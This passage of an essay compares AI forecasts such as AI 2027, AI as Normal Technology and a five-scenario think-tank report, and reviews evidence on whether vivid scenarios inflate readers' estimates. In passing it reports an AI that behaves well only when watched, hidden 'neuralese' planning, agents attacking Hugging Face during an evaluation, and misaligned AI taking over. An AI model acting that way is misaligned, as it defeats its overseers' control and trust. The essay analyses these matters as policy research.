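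Another trader might think the scenario impossible but sell because she expects the first reader to sell. The price falls either way. A quick recovery would be just as ambiguous, because readers might have changed their minds or traders might have expected the panic to end. Laboratory experiments can measure belief more directly by asking people how likely they think an event is.

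## AI as Normal Technology and the five-scenario report (2025): two alternatives to a single story

Flight objected to Citrini's timetable partly because new technologies spread slowly. Two Princeton computer scientists, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, had already built a forecast on that idea and drawn a policy from it. They published *AI as Normal Technology* with the Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University in April 2025, the same month as *AI 2027*. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, and they expect AI to transform the economy too, but over decades. They think people can keep control of it without drastic laws or a technical breakthrough. They call this the median outcome and don't tell it as a story, so the essay has no fictional company and almost no dates.

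### Why it would take decades

Narayanan and Kapoor separate three processes that run at different speeds. Invention produces new methods, such as large language models. Innovation turns those methods into products. Diffusion spreads the products through workplaces, habits and laws. A laboratory breakthrough speeds up invention, but innovation and diffusion have their own limits.

The electrification of factories shows how slow diffusion can be. For nearly 40 years after Edison opened his first central power station, electricity did little for productivity. The gains came after owners rebuilt their factories around production lines and changed how they hired and trained workers. AI use in 2024 was widespread but shallow. One study found that 40% of American adults used generative AI that August, but that it accounted for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

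Innovation is slow where mistakes have serious consequences. The game-playing program AlphaZero learned chess in a few hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars improved through a similar loop of practice and correction, but the process took over two decades because developers had to keep each round safe. Epic, a medical software company, made a tool for spotting sepsis that did well in the company's own tests but missed two thirds of cases in hospitals. One of the tool's inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics, which revealed the diagnosis in old records but didn't help doctors who had not yet made it.

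The comparison with electricity is weakest inside the AI companies. OpenBrain, the company in *AI 2027*, can use each new model for its own research immediately, without persuading hospitals to adopt it or rebuilding factories. Narayanan and Kapoor say their argument would hold even if methods improved arbitrarily fast, because they think the benefits and risks of AI come mainly from deployment, not development. Their dispute with Kokotajlo therefore depends on whether an AI system can do serious harm before anyone deploys it.

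### Keeping power away from AI

Narayanan and Kapoor describe loss of control as happening in two steps. A capable AI system gains power, meaning the ability to change its surroundings, and then uses it against people. Those who fear superintelligence doubt that anyone can prevent the first step, so they try to make sure that the AI has the right goals. Narayanan and Kapoor focus on preventing the first step through audits, monitoring, automatic cut-offs and "least privilege", a rule from computer security that gives a program access only to what its task requires. Control would then depend on thousands of ordinary decisions about what each system can access, rather than on one committee's decision, as in *AI 2027*.

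Narayanan and Kapoor also expect companies to drop dangerous systems in the ordinary course of business. If a robot told to fetch paperclips as fast as possible stole them, its owner would shut it down long before anyone trusted it with a factory. Agent-4 would pass that test, because it behaves well whenever people can check. They call such deception "a mere engineering problem", though an important one, and point out that developers can examine a system's internals and use other AI to detect it. OpenBrain's researchers can't yet examine a model that way, so the two sides disagree partly about how fast methods for doing so will improve.

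The attack on Hugging Face that Kokotajlo described to the Senate counts against the essay here. METR (2026), in its *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, traced the attack to OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation, so the harm came from testing rather than from a product in use. Narayanan and Kapoor could fairly answer that the tighter isolation they recommend would have stopped it. But they also expected market forces to make companies control their systems properly, and OpenAI, one of the richest companies in the field, had not done so.

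AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six of the essay's claims, including slow diffusion and the idea that control is enough without alignment. It also objects to treating catastrophic misalignment as a "speculative" risk and giving it low priority. Narayanan and Kapoor call a risk speculative when further research could show that it is zero. Their example is an asteroid that astronomers in early 2025 gave a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, until more measurements settled the question. Astronomers had years to take those measurements before any impact, but if an AI system hides its goals until it has power, the decisive evidence may come too late to act on.

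Narayanan and Kapoor leave military AI out of their analysis because it is classified and has its own dynamics. That is a reasonable limit for an essay, but it means they do not answer Aschenbrenner's claim that governments will want superintelligence for war.

### Which claims readers can check

The essay attaches no date to "decades" and gives no probabilities. It does make two concrete predictions: that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting geopolitical events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interest. Neither prediction has a deadline, and Narayanan and Kapoor admit that it isn't clear how much allowance to make for minor human weaknesses such as impatience.

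The prediction about persuasion already looks doubtful. In *AI systems out-persuade expert humans*, Hackenburg and colleagues (2026) found that AI beat debate champions and was nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at raising real donations. This doesn't strictly refute the prediction. Narayanan and Kapoor had dismissed an earlier test, in which people gave up a £20 bonus to charity, on the grounds that people often give to charity anyway. But they made the prediction because they thought trained people were already close to the limit of how persuasive anyone can be, and a nearly threefold gap is hard to reconcile with that view.

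According to a participant in the forum discussion *Is AI as normal technology a misnomer*, Narayanan also said he would change his view significantly if a fairly general-purpose personal assistant worked "out of the box" in 2025 or 2026. People could easily disagree about whether a given product meets this test.

The economic forecast has done better. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, 2026), Kapoor and Narayanan report that the journalist Derek Thompson accepts their view of the labour market, citing average GDP growth, unemployment below 5%, and rising employment and wages even in jobs that had seemed vulnerable. These figures are evidence against a rapid collapse like Citrini's, but much weaker evidence against *AI 2027*, which also predicts a fairly normal economy until AI can do nearly everything people can.

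Narayanan and Kapoor don't count every disappointment in AI as support for their thesis. When the poor reception of GPT-5 in August 2025 drew readers to their essay, *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology* warned that these readers might not have understood the thesis. Narayanan and Kapoor forecast how society absorbs AI, not how good the next model will be, so a run of impressive models wouldn't count against them either. The guide even asks why anyone should bother to state a worldview that is "almost tautological". If model releases can't refute the thesis, it needs some other test, and the essay itself hardly supplies one.

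### Whether resilience works if the forecast is wrong

The main policy in the essay is resilience, a society's ability to take a shock and keep working. Narayanan and Kapoor sort the measures into four groups:

- protecting the foundations of democracy, such as a free press and fair labour markets
- building the capacity to respond, through research on risks, transparency rules and technical experts in government
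- direct protection, such as early-warning systems, incident reports, whistleblower laws and AI tools for defenders
- spreading AI more widely, through competition, open models and several regulators instead of one

"AI as Normal Technology" opposes nonproliferation, which means limiting who can get powerful AI, for example by licensing it or banning open models. The paper argues that enforcement would have to become steadily harsher, because the knowledge is already widespread and training is getting cheaper. It also argues that if everyone depended on a few approved models, a flaw in one of them would affect everyone at once.

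Thompson agrees with them about jobs but not about safety. He fears cyberattacks and biological weapons, and thinks AI is unlike earlier technologies because even its developers don't know what abilities will emerge. Prospect's *Artificial intelligence isn’t magic. It’s just weird* (2025) had made a similar objection, that AI is far more unknowable than electricity. Kapoor and Narayanan concede in reply that an attacker doesn't have to wait for slow organisations to adopt anything. Their case for resilience therefore depends on whether defenders gain more from AI than attackers do, rather than on slow diffusion.

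They support this with the history of computer security. Programs that find software flaws have outperformed people for years and are free to download, yet defenders had better access to their own systems and turned these programs into standard tools. During the transition, 15-year-olds could at one stage bring down large shopping sites. Kapoor and Narayanan expect schools, hospitals and power grids to be at real risk this time, and they accept that restricting access to the most advanced systems might help in the short run. For biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials, measures that help whether or not an attacker uses AI.

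Kapoor and Narayanan also argue that AI has nothing like enriched uranium, the physical bottleneck that made nuclear nonproliferation partly enforceable. *AI 2040* treats chips as that bottleneck. This fits training the most advanced models, which takes an enormous data centre, but Kapoor and Narayanan's view fits running a copy of an older model, which takes far less hardware. They estimate that publicly available models are at most a few months behind the leaders. A delay of a few months would matter little if change takes decades, but it could matter a great deal on *AI 2027*'s timetable.

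Most of the advice would still be useful if the slow forecast proved wrong. Better hospital security and more experts in government would help in almost any future. The work has to start early, though, because a hospital can't replace all its computers in one summer. Buterin recommended many of the same defences and also wanted to slow superintelligence, and a government can do both.

The fourth group is different because, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge, open models and wider competition could make a superintelligence harder to control. They would proceed cautiously and be ready to change course. A government can change its rules about regulators or competition, but it can't recall a model that thousands of people have downloaded. This makes the fourth group the least safe part of their advice, and it is also the part furthest from what Kokotajlo and his colleagues would accept.

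### What the two camps agreed on

In July 2025 Kapoor, Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project and the security researcher Nicholas Carlini attended a two-day workshop where the participants looked for strong disagreements about the near future but found none. Carlini then drafted a joint statement, which he revised with Kapoor, Larsen, Kokotajlo, Lifland and Narayanan. The magazine Asterisk published it that November as *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*.

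The agreement depends on the term "strong AGI", which means AI that can learn, adapt and work on its own at least as well as the best humans, and do virtually everything faster and more cheaply. All six accept that AI will be a normal technology before strong AGI exists, and that it would not be normal if companies built and deployed strong AGI within the next decade. Narayanan and Kapoor say that in that case their view has failed or is no longer useful. This gives their forecast a date of roughly 2035, which it lacked before.

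They also agreed that AI might match or beat expert humans on most existing benchmarks by 2027 or 2028, possibly including the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles, yet still be unable to book a flight reliably at the end of 2029. The ARC Prize Foundation's best verified score on ARC-AGI-3 rose from about 0.5% in March 2026 to 62.7% in September on its standard set-up, according to its page *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

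Both camps may have been too cautious in another forecast they shared. The group thought that in early 2029 AI would probably still be unable to discover new science independently. In October 2026 OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* presented 722 manuscripts from an unreleased model, many with proofs that a computer can check. This doesn't settle the matter, because mathematics needs no laboratory and OpenAI says some of the results could contain errors.

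They found it easier to agree on policy than their reputations suggest:

- Fund research on alignment, but also build controls that work if alignment fails.
- Keep today's AI from running critical systems on its own, including nuclear weapons, data centres and government decisions.
- Require companies to explain their safety measures, and have independent auditors test their models during and after training.
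- Protect whistleblowers and independent safety researchers.
- Build enough expertise in government to follow what the companies are doing.
- Encourage useful AI to spread through the economy.
- Watch for rapid, secret gains in capability inside a company.

The last item matters most to the argument about resilience. A government that plans to change course if the slow forecast fails must be able to tell when it has, and the first signs may appear in a company's private research. Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that AI improving itself will lead to superintelligence, but they acknowledge that they are more likely to be wrong if AI does begin to improve itself. In 2026 they complained that the US government had taken no concrete action even on shared proposals such as transparency and auditing.

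| Question | Kokotajlo, Larsen and Lifland | Narayanan and Kapoor |
|---|---|---|
| Where would strong AGI come from? | Automated research inside AI companies | Long experience in the real world |
| Will it arrive within ten years? | More likely than not | They don't expect it soon |
| When will agents stop making absurd mistakes? | Probably within ten years | Probably much later |
| What do high benchmark scores show? | Some are important evidence that automated research is near | Little about whether AI can replace people at work |
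| Can controls work without alignment? | Only on weaker systems | They can help manage the effects of AI |

Few events before about 2029 would settle these disputes, because both sides expect AI systems to score well on tests but be unreliable assistants. The group said it was working on measures that could distinguish the two futures sooner. Until those exist, politicians can't treat an uneventful year as proof that either side is right.

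### From 512 combinations to five scenarios

The Centre for Future Generations (CFG), a Brussels think tank, responded to the same uncertainty by publishing five scenarios instead of choosing one forecast. *Advanced AI* (Özcan, Juijn and colleagues, July 2025) gives each scenario two endings.

CFG used morphological analysis, which means listing the main uncertainties, giving each a few possible values and combining them. It started with 25 uncertainties and kept nine, aiming for ones that didn't simply cause or follow from one another. It turned each into a yes-or-no question with a threshold, such as whether AI can speed up the whole of AI research at least threefold, or whether at least 20 countries, including the United States and China, have signed a binding limit on advanced AI. Nine yes-or-no questions give 2⁹, or 512, possible worlds.

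The team then discarded worlds that it considered inconsistent, implausible or irrelevant to policy. It describes four rules that together would reduce the 512 worlds to 210. It reduced those to about ten by grouping similar worlds and judging which ones policymakers most needed to see, partly because it didn't want to overwhelm readers.

Some of the rules are debatable. One removes any scenario with a US–China arms race but no automated AI research, on the assumption that governments wouldn't treat AI as a security priority without such automation. Yet a US commission had already called for a Manhattan Project-style programme in 2024. Another rule excludes treaty-free scenarios in which one developer is a year ahead of everyone while the American lead over China is under a year. That combination is impossible if the leading developer is American but possible if it is Chinese, so on CFG's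 own definitions the rule removes every treaty-free world in which China is a year ahead.

CFG also consulted 20 experts from universities, civil society and government, excluding people who worked in the industry. The experts commented on drafts and met for discussions, loosely following the Delphi method, in which experts give their views over several rounds. In the first draft, the arms race led to war, but some experts expected the rivals to be more careful, so CFG wrote both endings. Kokotajlo and Lifland were in the group, but Narayanan and Kapoor are not on the published list.

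The Centre for Future Generations' *The future of AI* places its five scenarios on two scales, the speed of progress and how far development is concentrated in a few hands.

| Scenario | What happens | First ending | Second ending |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plateau | Good data runs short and investment dries up | *A Bright Winter*: modest, cheap AI that people find useful | *Decentralised Mayhem*: hackers exploit an open model |
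| Big AI | A few US companies dominate | *The Agent Economy*: digital workers bring growth but workers lose out | *Silicon Blackmail*: governments can't challenge the companies |
| Arms Race | The US and China launch huge state-backed projects | *Hot War*: China invades Taiwan | *Multipolar World*: a tense balance |
| Diplomacy | A serious AI incident leads to international talks | *Licensed Utopia*: stable rules and shared revenue | *Unstable Pause*: secret work continues |
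| Take-off | AI automates its own research | *The Cognitive Revolution*: abundance, with people barely in charge | *Loss of Control*: misaligned AI takes over |

*Decentralised Mayhem* reads like a reply to Narayanan and Kapoor. In it, a company releases an open model with safeguards that seem to hold. Researchers break them by December 2027, and the unrestricted copies help criminals attack shops, delivery networks and local governments. In *A Bright Winter*, by contrast, open models keep prices low and people have time to adapt. Together, the two scenarios suggest that slower progress doesn't by itself determine whether open models are safe.

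Covering ten endings leaves less room for each. In *Loss of Control*, AI systems with conflicting goals secretly negotiate and build a common successor, which confines humanity to a few comfortable zones. The idea is interesting, but it gets only a few hundred words, and no supplement explains how the systems acquired those goals. CFG gives numbers for only two trends, training compute and RE-Bench scores, and calls its RE-Bench figures demonstrative. It makes fewer claims that can be tested the way titotal tested *AI 2027*'s timeline model.

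*AI Scenarios 2030* (2026), from the British government's science office, GO-Science, uses a similar method. It combines six uncertainties into five scenarios, but leaves out any policy response so that officials can add their own. CFG's Diplomacy scenario, by contrast, already includes international talks. That helps readers picture the talks, but makes it harder to use the scenario to judge whether governments should seek a deal.

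### Choosing policies that work in all five

CFG's follow-up report, *AI Preparedness*, used the five scenarios to compare more than 40 policies for Europe. Evaluators rated each policy for urgency, political prospects, difficulty and performance across the scenarios, and each evaluator chose ten favourites. CFG kept 20 policies and flagged any that at least three evaluators thought had serious drawbacks in some scenario.

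One of the 20 is a single European capital market, which would make it easier for AI companies to raise money. CFG rates it critical in Big AI and Arms Race, essential in Take-off, important in Diplomacy, and useful but less urgent in Plateau. Others include hiring AI experts into government at close to industry pay, using AI to defend critical infrastructure, and researching how to make open models harder to misuse. In the United States, Fist and Khan's *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* likewise proposes measures worth taking while the speed of progress is uncertain.

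A policy can do well in all five scenarios because it has little to do with AI. Economists had already recommended a single capital market to make Europe more competitive, and half of CFG's 20 policies extend beyond AI to areas such as energy, defence or finance. They may all be good ideas, but the scenarios did little to identify them.

Favouring policies that help in every scenario can also exclude valuable insurance against one of them. Suppose that hiring more experts is worth 4 points in every scenario, and that an emergency system for halting dangerous training runs is worth 30 points in Take-off and nothing elsewhere. Hiring experts scores higher in four of the five scenarios. But the emergency system is worth more on average if Take-off has a 20% chance, at 6 points, and less if the chance is 5%, at 1.5 points.

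CFG considered giving probabilities but decided against it because it wanted readers to take each future seriously instead of debating which was most likely. Narayanan and Kapoor go further and argue that probabilities of AI disaster have no sound basis, since there are no similar past events to count and forecasters' guesses can differ by orders of magnitude. These are good reasons to distrust a precise figure. But five scenarios of similar length can easily look equally likely, and CFG made this worse by choosing them partly to be thought-provoking and then announcing in a press release that a *‘Business-as-usual’ AI future is impossible* because every scenario involved major change. The fact that these five scenarios all involve major change doesn't rule out a future without it.

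A government still has to decide how much to spend on each danger, and any budget implies some view of the odds. A rough range is often enough to choose between policies. In the invented example, the emergency system is the better choice whenever Take-off has more than about a 13% chance, so officials whose estimates range from 20% to 50% can choose it without agreeing on a number.

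## Do detailed scenarios make people believe more than the evidence supports?

In the example of the emergency system, an official who puts the chance of Take-off at 10% would refuse to pay, but might agree after a gripping story raises her estimate to 20%. She would be right to change her mind if the story taught her something true about AI, but if she was only responding to how vivid it was, the budget would depend on the style of the writing.

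In his 2025 review, *The “AI 2027” Scenario*, Gary Marcus calls *AI 2027* "a work of fiction, not a work of science" and thinks it persuades mainly through its writing. He shares its aim of getting people to act on AI risk, but with help from the novelist Ewan Morrison he lists the techniques that he thinks hide gaps in the argument. Interactive graphs and many citations make the page look like science. Just when a reader might ask how Agent-3 works, the story moves to a briefing where the president's advisers agree that AGI is close. The language starts out fairly neutral and later becomes emotional. *The methodological limits of the AI 2027 forecast* likewise objects to speculative fiction "dressed up as rigorous analysis".

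The charge combines three claims about readers:

- Added detail makes an outcome seem more likely to them.
- A story gets them to accept weak arguments that they would question in a plain report.
- They remember the plot and forget the uncertainty that the authors stated.

These are claims about psychology, so mistakes in the forecast can't prove them. The errors titotal found in the timeline model show that the evidence for 2027 was weaker than it looked, but they don't show how much the story persuaded anyone.

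### What multiplying the steps proves

Marcus supposes that the dark ending of *AI 2027* needs eight things to happen, gives each a 5% chance, and multiplies the chances to get about one in 26 billion. He calls 5% generous, but the result depends almost entirely on that choice.

| Chance of each step | All of five steps | All of eight steps |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 43% |
| 80% | 33% | 17% |
| 70% | 17% | 6% |
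| 5% | 1 in 3.2 million | 1 in 26 billion |

The rows for 80% and 70% are a better warning to readers than Marcus's own figure. Someone who gives each of five steps an 80% chance should still put the odds at about two to one against the whole story. At 70%, the odds are about five to one against. Readers can easily miss this because, on each page, they consider only whether the next event is plausible.

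Defenders of a scenario have two replies. One is that the steps are correlated. Multiplying 70% by itself is correct if the steps are independent, or if 70% is already the chance of each step given the ones before it. Marcus assumes independence for simplicity, but several steps in *AI 2027* depend on whether automated researchers greatly speed up AI research. Suppose there is an even chance that they do. If they do, each of five steps has a 95% chance, and if they don't, each has a 45% chance. Each step still has a 70% chance overall, but the chance of all five is

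0.5 × 0.95⁵ + 0.5 × 0.45⁵ ≈ 40%

instead of 17%. The price of this reply is that nearly all of the 40% now depends on one assumption. If someone showed that automated researchers don't speed up research much, the chance of the whole story would fall to about 2%.

The other reply is that an outcome can come about in several ways. China's theft of Agent-2 helps explain why OpenBrain's committee is in a hurry, but a company could lose control of its AI without any theft. If a story has five steps, each 80% likely, and the conclusion doesn't need two of them, the exact story has a 33% chance and the conclusion has at least 51%. Marcus also counts delay as failure, saying that one late step would push back the entire timeline, perhaps by decades. But the ending could still happen later, and he accepts that he can't rule out AGI within ten years.

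Kokotajlo thinks his exact scenario is very improbable, so Marcus's calculation refutes a claim nobody made. But Marcus is right that *AI 2027* gives no probabilities for other scenarios, so readers who hear that other routes exist can't tell whether their combined probability is 5% or 50%.

### The forecasters in Istanbul

Marcus compares *AI 2027* to a puzzle about a woman called Linda. In *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983), Tversky and Kahneman described her as a bright, outspoken former philosophy student who had cared about discrimination and joined anti-nuclear demonstrations. They asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the feminist bank teller, but that can't be more likely, because every feminist bank teller is a bank teller. Judging a combination of events more probable than one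 of the events it contains is called the conjunction fallacy.

The paper that presents the Linda problem also includes a test much closer to forecasting. In July 1982 Tversky and Kahneman questioned 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul. Most were professional analysts, and many had used scenarios in their work. Some estimated the chance that the United States and the Soviet Union would suspend all diplomatic relations in 1983. Others estimated the chance of both that suspension and a Soviet invasion of Poland. Tversky and Kahneman also gave similar pairs of questions to 245 Canadian students. The table gives the geometric mean of the estimates.

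| Outcome in 1983 | Added cause | Who answered | Outcome alone | With the cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US–Soviet relations suspended | Russia invades Poland | Forecasters | 0.14% | 0.47% |
| US oil consumption falls 30% | Oil prices rise dramatically | Forecasters | 0.22% | 0.36% |
| Flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | Earthquake in California | Students | 2.2% | 3.1% |

Mentioning an invasion of Poland made a diplomatic break seem more than three times as likely, even to professional forecasters. Tversky and Kahneman suggest that people start from how likely the effect would be if the cause happened. A break would be quite likely after an invasion, and this raises their estimate that both will happen. In another problem, adding a motive made a murder seem more likely. They found that this tended to happen when the motive explained the act well, seemed fairly likely and would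 not have occurred to the reader. Neuralese in *AI 2027* fits this description. Few readers would have thought of it, and it explains well why nobody notices what Agent-4 is planning.

This is good evidence that detail can raise judged probability, but it doesn't show how large the effect is for AI scenarios. All the estimates in the table are tiny, and the biggest difference is less than one percentage point. An estimate of 40% couldn't triple, because it would exceed 100%. Tversky and Kahneman also designed their problems to produce errors, and they warn that the results don't show how common such errors are in general.

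The wording of the question also matters a great deal. Tversky and Kahneman asked students what percentage of men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. 65% of the students wrongly gave the combination the higher figure. The error rate fell to 25% when students were asked how many of 100 men fitted each description, and to 11% when they first estimated how many of the men were over 55. In *Gigerenzer versus Kahneman and Tversky*, Collins describes the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer's argument that asking about frequencies makes many such biases disappear. Collins has some sympathy with that approach but not with the wish to dismiss the original findings. Both views lead to the same advice for scenario essays. Writers could ask readers to imagine 100 futures and say in how many the theft happens, and in how many of those the committee carries on,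 since few readers will do this unprompted.

The two groups' answers in the Istanbul experiment conflict, so at least one group was wrong, but the experiment doesn't show which. This further limit matters more for the charge against *AI 2027*. The question about Poland may have inflated the estimate. Or the forecasters who didn't see it may have overlooked the most likely route to a break, in which case 0.47% was closer to the truth. The oil question gives some support to the second explanation. Tversky and Kahneman suspect that the effect was smaller there because anyone who pictures a 30% fall in oil use thinks of higher prices anyway. If so, a scenario changes people's estimates most when it names a cause they would have missed, which is also when they can learn most from it.

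### Picturing an event

Scenario essays also ask readers to picture events, which may be enough to change their estimates. Before the 1976 US presidential election, Carroll asked 97 students to imagine either Jimmy Carter or Gerald Ford winning (*The Effect of Imagining an Event on Expectations for the Event*, 1978). Students who had imagined Carter winning then rated his victory as more likely than did students who had imagined Ford winning. Some students also had to explain the victory they imagined, but their predictions were no different, which suggests that imagining the outcome was enough to change their estimates.

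Kitzmann and Mistele, in *The Availability Heuristic*, point out that Carroll's students knew the event was hypothetical. Labels such as Citrini's "a scenario, not a prediction" may therefore do less than authors hope to keep readers from finding a scenario more likely once they have imagined it. Szpunar and Schacter (2012) report that others, including Gregory, Cialdini and Carpenter in 1982, later found the same effect with personal events. People who imagined committing a crime, winning a prize or catching a disease rated the event as more likely to happen to them than people who had not imagined it did.

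The effect has limits. In Carroll's second experiment, 93 students imagined a good or bad season for a college football team. Imagining a good one made them more likely to predict an invitation to a major end-of-season game, but it didn't change their predictions of the team's record. Replications of these small studies are hard to find. Difficulty can also reverse the effect. Kitzmann and Mistele describe an experiment by Schwarz and colleagues in which people recalled either 6 or 12 occasions when they had been assertive. Those who had to recall 12 rated themselves less assertive, apparently because recalling that many was hard. Similarly, a reader who struggles to picture covering the prairies with robot factories might think it less likely as a result.

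Imagining an option may also affect decisions. *Imagine Before You Decide* (2025) finds that people who imagine one option in detail are more likely to choose it. The paper cautions policymakers about this effect but leaves open what happens when people imagine several options. That question matters to the two groups that use scenarios to choose policies. The AI Futures Project imagined Plan A in far more detail than its rivals, while the Centre for Future Generations hoped that five scenarios would keep readers from fixing on one.

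Tversky and Kahneman's warning about scenarios applies more to *AI 2040* than to *AI 2027*. They say that people overrate an outcome that needs a series of likely steps, such as a plan succeeding, compared with an equally probable one that can happen in many unlikely ways, such as a plan failing. If a treaty has ten weak points and each independently has a 5% chance of breaking it, the chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.95¹⁰, or about 40%. A story in which the treaty works leaves out all of these failures, and each looks negligible on its own. The same bias would lead people to underrate a danger that can arise in many separate ways, which is how many people who worry about AI see the danger it poses.

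### Whether stories carry weak arguments

The claim that stories help weak arguments has the least evidence. Kitzmann and Mistele report a study in which Karyn Riddle had students watch television programmes that differed in how often and how vividly they showed violence. Students shown the most frequent and most vivid violence gave higher estimates of real crime and police immorality. Drama can evidently change beliefs about the world, but the programmes made no arguments, so the study doesn't show whether stories help weak ones.

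*The As-If Machine* (2026) tests a system in which a person and an AI together write a story about that person's life under a future policy. One experiment covered science funding (1,007 people) and another covered protecting satellites from hackers (894 people). In each, one control group read a short scenario by an expert on the same topic, and another wrote with the AI about something unrelated. On satellites, the personal stories changed policy attitudes by 0.54 standard deviations more than the expert's scenario did and by 0.67 more than unrelated writing. On science funding, the differences were only 0.16 and 0.10, and the 0.10 could easily be chance.

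Subtracting the gap to the expert's scenario (0.54) from the gap to unrelated writing (0.67) gives a rough estimate of the effect of reading the scenario, about 0.13 standard deviations. On science funding, the same subtraction gives −0.06. Both estimates are small, and the paper's published effects don't show whether either differs from zero. Reading a ready-made scenario seems to have done little, while writing a scenario about oneself could do a lot. *AI 2027* is longer and far more dramatic than an experimenter's vignette, but its readers are still reading about strangers.

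Marcus counts a switch to anthropomorphic language, which describes machines as if they were people, among the "literary tricks" in *AI 2027*. *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?* (Hou, Hao and colleagues, 2026) reports a more direct test of this complaint. American adults read several pages of explanatory articles about AI. Some read that nobody understands how the models "think", and others read the same facts without such words. Participants answered questions before and after reading, including whether people might lose control of AI. The wording made little or no difference to their answers. Hou and colleagues caution that effects might build up over repeated exposure. They also kept emotion out of the texts, so they tested only one of the techniques Marcus objects to.

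None of these experiments varied the quality of the arguments. A direct test would present the same claims as a story and as a plain report, with strong arguments in some versions and weak ones in others. If weak arguments changed readers' estimates by 2 points in a report and 9 in a story, while strong ones changed them by 10 in both, that would support Marcus. If the story added about 7 points for weak and strong arguments alike, it would be making readers more responsive in general without making them less critical.

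### What warnings about AI do to readers

Hou and colleagues had a fifth group read three published articles about catastrophic risks from AI, to check that a single reading session could change opinions at all. The 97 people in this group changed their views substantially and also began to describe AI in more human terms. One passage, which argued its point openly and had no plot, warned that AI might soon rival nuclear weapons in power and called for immediate action. If ordinary warnings can change people's views, a change of mind after reading *AI 2027* wouldn't show that the story form was responsible.

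Nobody appears to have published a study of readers' beliefs before and after reading *AI 2027* or any other scenario essay. The closest is a survey from a public event about a book. In March 2026, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, spoke at Harvard about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, which he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. He talked for 13 minutes, the physicist Greg Kestin questioned him and raised counterarguments for 35 minutes, and then the audience asked questions. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports the answers of 89 people who completed an anonymous survey both before and after the event.

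Their average estimate of the chance that AI causes extinction or something similarly bad rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Of the 35 people who changed their answers, 29 went up and 6 went down. Average confidence also rose, from 2.72 to 3.02 on a five-point scale. Newcomers moved most:

| Earlier familiarity with the topic | People | Raised estimate | Lowered estimate | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
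| A little | 15 | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
| Moderate | 31 | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Self-described expert | 10 | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Kestin and Soares see the rise in confidence as a sign that people had genuinely updated their beliefs. But a skilled speaker with poor arguments would produce the same pattern. Newcomers' views should shift the most if they have the most to learn, but also if they are the least able to spot a bad argument.

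Two comparisons weakly suggest that the event raised people's estimates more than the evidence supports. Newcomers and experts gave similar estimates before the event, but the newcomers' were higher afterwards, although people who are learning usually move towards those who already know the subject. The audience as a whole also moved further from AI researchers, whose average answer to a similar question in 2023 was 16.2%. The first comparison is weak because only two experts changed their answers and people judged their own expertise. The second is weak because the Harvard question told people to assume that companies would proceed largely unimpeded, while the researchers' question did not.

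The survey has no control group, so it can't separate the effect of the arguments from the pressure to agree with a speaker after listening to him for an hour. The audience had chosen to attend, and half of the study's authors were on stage making the case. Applied to *AI 2027*, the result suggests that an hour of argument can move interested newcomers by about ten points on the day, but it doesn't show whether the change lasts.

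Larger studies suggest the public is harder to persuade. In March 2024 researchers told people that AI capable of taking their jobs would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, those who read the early dates were not significantly more alarmed. A date alone, even an official-sounding one from experts, seems to have very little effect. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) work for organisations that campaign or do policy research on AI, so they have a practical interest in which messages work. They argue that messages about extinction have failed to mobilise people, and they think this is because people avoid thinking about death, find exponential growth hard to grasp and can't connect the danger with their own lives.

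The largest experiment, Hoes and Gilardi's *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025), tested the related fear that dramatic stories crowd out other concerns. It involved 10,800 people, according to Hoes's own summary, as cited in *Worries About AI Are Usually Complements Not Substitutes*. People still gave priority to present problems such as bias, misinformation and lost jobs, and the University of Zurich says they remained aware of present threats even when they had been reading apocalyptic warnings. This counts against the idea that a frightening story can easily sway the public. But the experiment measured what people worried about, and people can rank their worries sensibly while overestimating every one of them.

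### Whether the uncertainty gets through

Marcus praises the timelines supplement to *AI 2027* as thoughtful but argues that the main text never conveys the forecasters' uncertainty. He says the supplement shows that a superhuman coder could arrive in 2027, but that all three forecasters allow for much later dates and only one is even 50% confident of 2027.

He is right about the supplement, and the authors later put their medians in the foreword, which suggests that they saw the problem too. Some newspapers confused the mode with the median, so at least some professional readers missed the caveats. Marcus says he read only a little of the essay in draft, although according to a comment under titotal's critique, he had received all of it, including the research. If a critic with a special interest in the subject reads a draft this way, most of the public is unlikely to open the supplements.

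A reporter's mistake doesn't show what ordinary readers remember, but a simple survey could. A week after people read *AI 2027*, a researcher could ask them what chance it gave to superhuman AI by the end of 2027, and whether their own estimate had changed. If most said it gave 90%, they had missed or forgotten the caveats. If most remembered something near the real figures but had raised their own estimates to 90%, the caveats had made no difference even to readers who remembered them, and moving them to the top of the page wouldn't help.

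### Futures that people fail to picture

If people judge how likely an event is by how easily it comes to mind, as this evidence suggests, they will also underrate events that they can't picture. Kitzmann and Mistele describe a survey in which people thought that tornadoes killed more Americans than asthma, although asthma killed 20 times as many. Unlike tornadoes, asthma rarely makes the news. A vivid account of asthma deaths would have made those people's beliefs more accurate.

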